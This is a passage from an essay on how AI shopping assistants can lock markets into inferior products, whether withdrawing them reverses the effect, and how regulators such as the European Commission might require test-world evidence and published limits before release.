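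Withdrawing an assistant may also fail to undo its effects. How much is undone depends largely on whether people were following the assistant or one another. In an earlier example, half of all buyers followed an assistant that recommended the most-reviewed product, and the inferior product kept 57.5% of the market. If the developer withdraws the assistant and everyone then chooses unaided, the inferior product's share of new purchases immediately falls to 15%. But people still own the machines they already bought. If the town bought 10,000 machines before the withdrawal and buys 10,000 more afterwards, 36% of the total will be the inferior product.

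People may instead copy one another, as in the example with an S-shaped curve, where the inferior product's share tended to fall to about 2% if it was below 61% and to rise to about 88% if it was above. If the assistant has already pushed the share to 70%, the share will probably keep rising after the assistant is gone. A limit of 40% would have given the developer time to act, but one of 65% would have been useless because it is above the tipping point. A developer doesn't know the tipping point of a real market, but it can estimate one by starting test worlds with the product at different shares.

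The developer has options besides withdrawing the assistant. If people copy others because they take popularity as a sign of quality, publishing a battery test may be enough to stop them, since information cascades are fragile. The test would do much less if the leading product had improved through use, as in Arthur's model. The developer could also delay the release in some regions, which would preserve a comparison group and keep other products in use, but people there would have to wait for any benefits.

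### How much proof to demand

Requiring proof that a product won't harm society could block almost any technology. Nobody could have proved in advance how search engines would affect newspapers, for example. Even a limited requirement can be too strict. Suppose a regulator lists 20 harmful outcomes and requires that none of them occur in 59 test worlds. If each outcome has only a 0.1% chance of occurring in any one world, independently of the others, the product has a 69% chance of failing.

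Conditional claims don't require a forecast of the actual future, which would be the most unreasonable version of this demand. A regulator could also limit required test worlds to systems with very many users and to a few severe outcomes that would be hard to reverse. It should compare the results with what happens without the system, because people who rely on reviews and gossip can also settle on a bad vacuum cleaner, and blocking a better adviser would harm them.

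But someone has to choose the outcomes and the limits, and a developer could choose limits it will never reach. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who fear that duties to assess systemic risk may create only an appearance of control. Dai and colleagues point out that a developer running its own reporting system has the best information and can change the product directly, but may ignore the results. An outside organisation is more independent, but usually can't change the product.

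The European Commission is an exception. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying in September that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. However, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. That unit could hardly run test worlds for every major release. It could more easily require developers to publish their limits before release and give outside researchers the data to check whether a product has exceeded them.
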